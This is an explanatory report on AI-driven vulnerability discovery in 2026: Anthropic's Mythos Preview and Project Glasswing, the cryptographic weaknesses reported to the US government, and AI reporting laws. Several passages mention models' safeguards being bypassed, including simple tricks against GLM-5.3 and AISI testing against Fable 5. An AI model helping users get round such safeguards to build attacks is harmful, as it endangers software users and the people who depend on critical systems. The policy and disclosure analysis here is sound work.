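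The work was also cheap and needed little security expertise. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen other problems. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build complete attacks worried the company more than its ability to find flaws, and was one of the main reasons the company restricted the model.

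Anthropic also published a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, capabilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the 244-page card was the company's first for a model it was not offering commercially. A flyingpenguin blog post, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, complains that the card gives no count of the flaws and that the figure of "thousands" appears only in the announcements. The criticism is fair because readers had no list of flaws to check the most widely repeated claim against.

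### Proving knowledge of a flaw without revealing it

Anthropic withheld the model and almost all the details of the flaws the model had found. More than 99 per cent of them had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. As indirect evidence, the company said that outside experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and had given the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases.

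For 15 unpublished reports and attack programs, Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a document. Suppose one of them explains how to get past a phone's lock screen. The process works like this:

1. Anthropic runs the document through a public formula called SHA-3, which produces a string of 56 characters.
2. It publishes the string on 7 April and keeps the document secret.
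3. After the phone's maker releases a patch, Anthropic publishes the document.
4. Anyone can run the document through the same formula. If the string matches, Anthropic must have had exactly that document on 7 April.

The formula is easy to run but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse, so an attacker learns nothing useful from the string. Changing a single comma in the document produces a completely different string. To cheat, Anthropic would have to prepare two documents with the same string, which would take about 2<sup>112</sup> attempts, or 5 followed by 33 zeros. A very short document would be less secure, because an attacker could find it by running every likely sentence through the formula.

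A hash proves only that a file existed on a certain date. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could even be empty. A dishonest company could also publish many hashes and later reveal only the documents that made it look good, so it matters that Anthropic promised to reveal all 15, each within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Publishing a hash doesn't help defenders prepare, because it doesn't reveal what the flaw is.

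### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders the model itself through a programme called Project Glasswing. It had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic:

- Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft;
- Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA;
- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks;
- the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation.

Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it was continuing to discuss with US officials what the model could do in attack and defence.

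At first the partners worked under confidentiality agreements, which some had asked for. The agreements stopped partners from warning other companies about what they had learned. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in May that Anthropic had loosened the rules so partners could share findings with other companies, regulators and the public.

#### The 90-day report

Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose. It published an "initial update", *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May, halfway through that period. According to the update, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 400 of them in its own systems.

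The update also covered more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic had scanned itself. Anthropic had told the projects' developers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some of the developers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Anthropic published the update early and was unusually frank about the shortage of patches, so it kept its promise in the narrow sense. But the update consisted mostly of totals, with few details that outsiders could check. On the same day, the company launched a public ledger of its open-source findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger then went more than three months without an update.

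#### Counting the fixes

Garrity tracks the project for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. In November he reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger contained 37,966 findings and that Anthropic had marked only 217 of them as fixed. Since September, the ledger had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes.

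*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented 217 as the whole project's total number of fixes. That is much too low, because the ledger leaves out most of what partners repair in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The ledger was also incomplete for open-source software. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and by the end of November the company had confirmed 629 patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

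Even by the highest of these figures, open-source developers had patched only about one flaw in eight. When it launched a new security programme in October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws, which Garrity takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number is hard to interpret because attackers have never used more than a small share of known flaws, and they have less opportunity to use a flaw if defenders find and patch it first.

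### How much time defenders gained

Some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. After it, their lead over everyone else was short:

| When | Model | Who could use it | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The public | Less than three weeks |
| 9 June | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | The public, but a weaker model answered hacking questions | Nine weeks |
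| By early September | Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 | Anyone who downloaded it | Less than five months |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on its hacking tests, according to Ars Technica's *GPT-5.5 matches heavily hyped Mythos Preview in new cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did slightly better on expert-level tasks and became the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network. These tests measure what a model can do, but a member of the public might get less help, since a company can train a public model to refuse such requests or add filters that block them.

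Anthropic relied on that difference when it released Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use. Separate AI systems screened for questions about hacking, biology or chemistry and passed them to an older model. Outsiders in a reward scheme tested these safeguards for more than 1,000 hours and found no method that reliably got around all of them. Anthropic said, however, that AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial.

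The release of GLM-5.3 removed most of the remaining protection. Anyone can download this open-weight model, so its Chinese developer, Zhipu, cannot cut off a user who misbehaves. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI, the US testing body, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that in one comparison the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

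Defenders therefore had between three weeks and five months, depending on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Five months is long enough for a large company to repair its own products, but it was too short for many volunteer projects, as the ledger suggests, and for owners of old equipment that no longer gets updates. Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That is reassuring, though victims often discover attacks late and may never learn which tools the attacker used.

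### Was the announcement marketing?

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* quotes an unnamed industry figure with access to Glasswing, who said some of the public statements "were exaggerated" and that the model could not hack critical systems on command.

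Independent tests mostly support what Anthropic said in April. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" from earlier ones, which were already improving quickly. Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. A simulation may be easier than a real network with people defending it, so the industry figure could still be right about critical systems.

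When Schneier was writing in June, AISI had already found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview. He had also argued in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) that a smaller, cheaper model could do just as well with more guidance from its user. Mythos Preview probably led in early April, but only for weeks, and the idea that it was uniquely dangerous persisted after other models had caught up.

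Anthropic made some sacrifices to be cautious. It kept its best model off the general market for two months and gave away usage credits worth $100 million at its own prices, though they probably cost it much less to provide. In return it got enormous publicity and close relationships with some of the largest technology companies. Once the credits ran out, those companies could keep using the model for $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic may have been entirely sincere about the danger, since its warning was largely in line with its commercial interests.

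### Choosing whom to protect first

Anthropic chose which organisations would get the model, and most of the first were large American companies. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* objects that schools, hospitals and utilities with little money for security were left out, and adds that European governments wondered why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Smaller organisations might have to move to services run by the few companies with early access, which would make those companies even more powerful.

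The best defence of Anthropic's choice is that billions of people use the partners' software. A patch from Apple or Microsoft protects a hospital that installs it, even if its staff have never heard of Glasswing. Anthropic also widened the group fairly soon, announcing on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

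This was a reasonable way to choose, but outsiders had no say and no way to appeal. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work. The company also held dangerous secrets. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's remark that a private company now had powerful attacks on almost every well-known software project, and warns that thieves had much more reason to steal the model. At least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

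#### When the government stepped in

US officials also influenced who could use the models. In the spring, the White House reportedly resisted a plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version that Glasswing partners used. The company could not comply any other way, so it switched off both models for everyone.

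In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same. It argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, almost no company could release a new model.

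The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had spent two months telling officials how dangerous this class of model could be, which may have made them quicker to impose the restrictions. Other developers could conclude that it is safer to say less, especially if a rival with a comparable model faces no such restrictions.

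### Did the announcement warn rivals too?

When a developer announces a capability, competitors and hostile governments can learn what is possible, as Bostrom warned. Just Security expected the announcement to make Chinese companies work harder to catch up, partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones. Foreign governments also learned that American companies had a tool for attacking their systems and that they themselves could not use it for defense.

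OpenAI can hardly have copied the idea from Anthropic, because it released GPT-5.5 less than three weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement and must already have been developing it. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking, and AISI thinks the same is true of other models. Any company building a better coding assistant was therefore likely to arrive at a similar capability, even if Anthropic had announced nothing.

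The case of GLM-5.3 is less clear. Zhipu had nearly five months to react to the announcement, which may have encouraged it to test or improve the model's hacking skills. But without the announcement, a company outside Glasswing would have had less reason to speed up its patching before GLM-5.3 appeared.

### Wider access and shorter deadlines

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the small circle of partners with a larger system. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) it invited security professionals to apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include its most capable models with fewer restrictions on hacking. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists the levels as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Glasswing's existing members moved to the Specialized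 level. The models Anthropic sells to the public still block most hacking work.

From January 2027, Anthropic will also give software makers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others, instead of the usual 90, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains the change by saying that different models increasingly find the same flaws. VulnCheck's figures support this, showing that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November.

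The shorter deadlines will put more pressure on volunteers who are already struggling, although Anthropic says it will include a suggested patch where it can. In November the company admitted that some serious flaws were still unpublished after the old 90-day limit, and it gave the affected developers another 30 days.

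## The cryptographic weaknesses reported to the US government in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that much of the internet uses, and told the US government. Replacing such encryption takes years, while a software maker can often fix a flaw within 30 or 45 days. In December the public learned that the weaknesses existed, but not which methods they affected.

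### Public-key and post-quantum cryptography

Cryptography uses mathematics to scramble information and to prove who sent it. Two people who share a secret key can use it to scramble and unscramble their messages, but a shopper and an online shop have usually had no chance to agree on one. Public-key cryptography solves this by giving the shop a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and a private key, which is needed to unscramble it.

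RSA is one of the most widely used methods. In a toy version, a shop publishes the numbers 33 and 3 as its public key and keeps the number 7 private:

1. A customer who wants to send the number 4 multiplies three 4s together to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, which is 31.
2. The shop multiplies seven 31s together, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

An eavesdropper who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private number. Real RSA keys usually have more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to factor numbers that large. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method, relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys. Both methods can also produce digital signatures, which the owner makes with the private key and anyone can check with the public one. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to confirm that a coin's owner authorised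 a payment.

Cryptographers believe these mathematical problems are hard because decades of attempts to solve them quickly have failed, but nobody has proved it. One new idea could therefore weaken every system that relies on them.

A large enough quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers, could solve both problems. Nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that, as far as anyone knows, even a quantum computer could not solve quickly. NIST has published standards for it, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

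The switch to post-quantum cryptography is slow because it affects almost every device that communicates. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish. The most important systems must switch to post-quantum keys by 2030 and signatures by 2031. Some secrets are already at risk, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once someone can break the old methods.

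### From private reports to public warnings

Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They say they told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They mention no legal duty to report.

On 30 November Anthropic published different research, about a theoretical weakness in lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It had first shown the work to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers. Outside experts found the result interesting but saw no threat to cryptography in use. When officials issued a warning two days later, many people could not tell whether it concerned the same research.

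The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, issued that warning on 2 December. It told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, partly because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The NSA also issued a calmer statement with the White House cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. That night, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the NSA's guidance.

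On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The same day, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had found the weaknesses. The companies confirmed that report two days later, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

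In its own short statement that evening, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's reported research, and told organisations to switch to them faster.

By 5 December, the public knew the following:

| Question | What is public | What is still secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models | When they found them, how, and whether both found the same ones |
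| What do they affect? | Some cryptography in current use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | Which algorithms |
| How serious are they? | US and British officials and both companies see no immediate threat to the public | How much easier an attack becomes, and whether it would need a quantum computer |

Besides the US government and the NCSC, at least one company, Cloudflare, received a briefing. Some independent cryptographers apparently know more as well. Soghoian understands that they have sworn to keep the details secret and could lose access to further information if they speak.

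If the two companies found the same weakness within months of each other, a third laboratory could probably find it too, and keeping the method secret would delay others only briefly. If they found different weaknesses, there may be many more to find. The public cannot tell which is true, and the statement gives no date for releasing the details. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised to publish each of its 15 hashed Mythos Preview documents within a fixed period.

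### Guesses about the algorithm

With so little information, experts studied the NSA's guidance for clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, published the most detailed reading. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA and a larger curve might still serve as a stopgap. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of those curves was broken. Neither the companies nor any government has confirmed this.

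Valsorda's inference is sensible but far from certain. The NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as one temporary substitute. But Matishak and Martin point out that none of the methods it listed for removal is approved for US national security systems. A list based only on the existing rules could have looked much the same.

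Even if the rumour is true, "broken" can mean different things. Cryptographers often use the word for any attack that is clearly faster than they thought possible, even if it is still impractical. Suppose everyone believed that finding a private key took 2<sup>128</sup> steps, and an attacker's computer could do a billion billion steps a second. A discovery that cut the work to 2<sup>110</sup> steps would make the attack about 260,000 times faster, but it would still take around 40 million years. If the discovery cut the work to 2<sup>70</sup> steps, the attack would take 20 minutes. People might call the method broken in both cases, but only the second would require an emergency response.

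### How people reacted

On 2 December the NSA wrote that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the joint statement the same day, the NSA and the other two agencies said that recent AI advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

Both can be true, because a danger can be serious without being immediate. The NSA was also writing mainly for people who guard military secrets, some of which must stay secret for decades, while the joint statement was for everyone. But the NSA combined the new discoveries with the older worry about quantum computers, so readers could not tell how much of the urgency came from the discoveries. Some of it may have had another source, since *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that operators of national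 security systems already faced a deadline on 1 January.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, made the warning sound more urgent, writing "Do not ignore this" and adding that his company had been briefed but could not yet share all the details. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He later backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. In *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), the security expert Adam Shostack calls those guidelines "not very clear" and sends readers to four outside interpretations. Operators of important systems were therefore relying partly on blog posts by people who might know no more than they did.

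Other experts urged calm. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, described the change as a strategic priority and said people were reading too much into the warnings. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Investors reacted before anyone could tell them whether their holdings were affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Bitcoin was especially sensitive because it depends on elliptic-curve signatures and has no single company that can order an upgrade. After Anthropic and OpenAI issued a reassurance on 5 December, its price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's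 *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). The two companies had not said whether Bitcoin's signatures were safe, which was what investors most needed to know.

The partial disclosure led Google and Mozilla to speed up their moves to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. The best argument for a warning without details is that operators could act on it without knowing which algorithm was weak, because the same post-quantum standards replace both RSA and elliptic curves.

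But most organisations cannot replace everything at once. Suppose a hospital protects its patient records with RSA and uses elliptic-curve signatures to check updates to its medical devices. If the weakness affects only elliptic curves, the hospital should start with the devices, since a forged update could harm patients. If it affects only RSA, the records should come first. If both are safe for another ten years, the hospital could take the time to test each change. Soghoian fears a hurried upgrade like the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning, and warns that important systems could fail during it.

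A more precise warning would have helped the hospital, but it would also have helped attackers find the weakness. Any useful advice about what to replace first gives clues about what is weak, as Valsorda's reading of the guidance showed. NIST may soon face the same problem, because it has promised a faster timetable for retiring its older standards. If it retires one method much sooner than another, people will infer that the first is weaker.

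### Should the companies keep looking?

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that cryptography earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which gives this argument some support, though both have access to unusually capable models. The argument also suits them commercially, since it is a case against restricting their own work.

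Both companies are restricting what other people can do, by strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is a sensible precaution, but it could stop university cryptographers from using the best models to find the next weakness or to check the companies' claims. If so, the companies and the government would hold more of the field's knowledge.

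On 6 December Reuters reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA was considering a first look at any significant finding from AI-assisted codebreaking research, and security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said that Anthropic's pause began in October and had delayed it by nearly two months. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause and said it is not slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). There is not enough public evidence to tell which account is right.

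OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies do this work and who sees the results. Soghoian disagrees, because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts also say the controls would harm national security.

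The proposals resemble the rules that turned SILEX, a private invention, into a government secret. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the US government classified it. But secrecy is likely to be shorter-lived in cryptography than in uranium enrichment, because a mathematical method can be sent by email, while enrichment needs specialised equipment that customs officers can look for. If companies expect that reporting a weakness will halt their research, they will also have a reason to report less or to do the work abroad.

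### Who should decide what to publish?

The companies know the findings best, and so far they have kept the dangerous parts secret. But nobody elected them to decide how long banks, hospitals and foreign governments should go without an explanation. Their researchers may also be tempted to publish too soon to get credit for a major discovery.

The NSA has the expertise to judge the findings and the security to protect them. However, while the world takes years to fix a weakness, the agency's codebreakers could have access to systems that have not switched. In its favour, the NSA publicly urged people to switch, which would end that access, and it told Britain about the discovery. How long it waited is unknown because the companies have withheld the dates of their discoveries. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and was using them. He has no evidence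 of this, and only people with access to classified information could say whether it is true. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably does not apply.

NIST writes the civilian standards and does not spy on anyone, so it might seem the natural choice, but Soghoian complains that it said very little. It posted its only statement late on 3 December, named no algorithms, and apparently addressed Anthropic's published lattice research rather than the secret findings. NIST could reasonably reply that naming a weak algorithm would help attackers, but it could have said whether it had seen the secret findings without revealing how to exploit them.

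Outside cryptographers saw Anthropic's lattice papers before publication and could then explain publicly why the work was not an emergency. This suggests that secret findings would be better reviewed by a permanent group that included NIST, independent cryptographers and people who run hospitals and banks, as well as the NSA. Its members would need clearances, and each additional person who knew the secret would make a leak more likely. But people with no stake in codebreaking could then help judge how serious a weakness was and set a date for reconsidering whether to publish it.

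Even a fair group would struggle to choose when to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have protected their systems by mid-2027, but Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and some US agencies have until 2035. Publishing in 2027 would expose organisations that had not finished, while waiting until 2035 would rely on nobody else finding the weaknesses for nearly a decade.

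## Reporting duties for AI developers and the proposed clearinghouse

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses they had found. A few years earlier, an executive order had required developers to report some dangerous test results. Since then, researchers have designed more complete reporting systems, and three American states and the European Union have adopted reporting laws. Most of these laws cover accidents better than discoveries.

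### The federal reporting rule of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

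According to the text that the White House issued, companies had to report:

- training that they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four abilities: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and self-replication. This was a duty to disclose capabilities, because it applied even if nobody had come to harm. But before the guidance was written, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

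The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president ensure American industry can supply the country's defence. The law lets the government demand information for studies of industry. When Commerce proposed detailed rules in the Federal Register (2024), it therefore argued mainly that the armed forces and their suppliers would need reliable AI models. The last reason it gave was that an enemy might use such models to develop weapons.

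Under the proposed rule, a company planning to start a large training run in August would have had to notify Commerce by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covered the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions about the company's tests and security, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The department promised to keep the answers confidential.

Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to require 5,000 hours of work a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. The estimate may be low, but even several times as much work would be a small burden for companies that can afford to train such models.

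The legal basis was a bigger weakness, because the government had previously used this power for limited surveys of the defence industry, and an open-ended reporting duty might not have survived a court challenge. Commerce sent developers one compulsory survey in January 2024 but never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. CIO Dive reports that he considered the duty to submit safety tests too burdensome.

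### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

In June 2024, while the order was still in force, a group of researchers proposed a more complete system after interviewing 66 experts. They adapted the software industry's practice of coordinated disclosure. At its centre would be a clearinghouse, an office that collects reports and passes them to people who can act on them. A report would go through six steps:

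1. A finder discovers a weapons-relevant capability. The finder could be the developer, a tester it has hired, an independent researcher or a government evaluator.
2. The finder sends a standard form to the coordinator, preferably a government office that Congress has set up for the purpose. The form covers the tests, their results, any safeguards and the computing power behind the model.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports by urgency. The researchers suggested copying a system for software flaws that uses labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act".
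4. The coordinator passes serious reports to a working group for that kind of danger. The health department might lead on biological weapons, for example, and the cybersecurity agency CISA on hacking.
5. The working group checks the finding and prepares defences, while the developer restricts or delays the model if necessary.
6. The public learns of the capability later, once defenders have had as much time as possible.

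The third step works only if everyone means the same thing by terms such as "high" risk. The researchers point out that one person might use the word for a danger likely to kill 10 people and another for one likely to kill 1,000. The last step is the least developed, because the proposal includes no equivalent of the 90-day deadline for software flaws. When a defence takes years to build, as with cryptography, somebody would have to decide how long to delay telling the public.

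The researchers estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. That works out at $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The budget would cover receiving and sorting the reports, but not vaccines or software repairs, which would cost far more.

#### A hypothetical hacking model

In the researchers' main example, tests partway through training show that a company's model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA repeats the tests, finds the results alarming and informs the National Security Council, which advises the president. Meanwhile, the company guards the model more closely and limits its release.

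Over the following months, federal agencies and the company use the model to find flaws in several kinds of infrastructure so that the owners can fix them. A year later, a hostile country develops a similar model and uses it to attack the United States, but the attack does little damage.

The case of Claude Mythos Preview followed the first half of this scenario fairly closely, even without a clearinghouse. But an open-weight model with similar hacking skills appeared before open-source developers had patched most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A coordinator could have brought in hospitals and water companies earlier, but it could not have increased the time volunteer programmers had to fix the flaws.

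Hacking is also one of the easier dangers to defend against, because a model that finds software flaws can help repair them. The researchers' second example is harder to defend against. In it, outside testers discover that an AI tool can design workable viruses, and many other people may be able to build a similar tool within six to twelve months. The government checks the designs in a military laboratory, asks the developer to vet its users, and works with DNA companies on better screening. It also starts work on vaccines, but they might not be ready before the tool spreads.

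### What each proposal would do about silence

Kolt and colleagues had published their reporting scheme two months earlier. It has no single coordinator. Developers would report to several government bodies, to one another and to independent experts, depending on the information. The two proposals deal with the main reasons for silence in different ways:

| Reason for silence | Clearinghouse | Kolt and colleagues |
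|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing trade secrets | Reports leave out the model's design, data and training methods, and public-records law exempts any trade secrets that remain | Only government receives these details, and a developer may choose which agencies see the most dangerous findings |
| Damage to reputation | The coordinator limits who can identify the developer | Competitors and experts receive reports without names |
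| Legal risk | Reporting does not expose a company to regulatory penalties | A safe harbour protects companies from liability for taking part |
| Rivals that stay silent | Congress requires all leading developers to report | Only developers that contribute information receive it |
| Confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal | Whistleblowers get legal protection and a channel staffed by AI experts | No specific measure |
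| Nowhere to report | One office accepts every kind of report | Specialist agencies receive reports in their own fields |

The clearinghouse protects trade secrets better because the government never receives the most valuable ones. But officials who know nothing about a developer's methods will find it harder to predict when others could copy the capability. They would have to rely on clues such as how much computing power the developer used to achieve it.

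Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they cooperate in good faith. This could hold a voluntary group together, though someone would have to judge each company's good faith. Their rule that only contributors receive information would do less to attract the leading developer, which may have little to learn from the others.

With a single office, independent researchers would know where to go, but keeping many dangerous secrets in one place would risk leaks. Kolt and colleagues' scheme spreads the secrets among agencies, but it also risks leaks because it sends some of them to competitors and outside experts.

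### The laws in late 2026

By December 2026 only the Californian and European laws were in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then changed it to match California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes as modelled on the California and New York laws.

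The EU's AI Act has applied to the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies may sign a supplementary code of practice to show that they comply.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Who reports** | Developers of models that took over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train; those with revenue above $500 million have extra duties | Large developers of such models | Large developers of such models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations |
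| **Incidents to report** | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | The same four | "Serious incidents", such as deaths or major disruption of infrastructure |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
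| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
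| **Protection of secrets** | Public-records exemption; companies may redact what they publish | Largely follows California | Largely follows California | Officials must protect confidential information |
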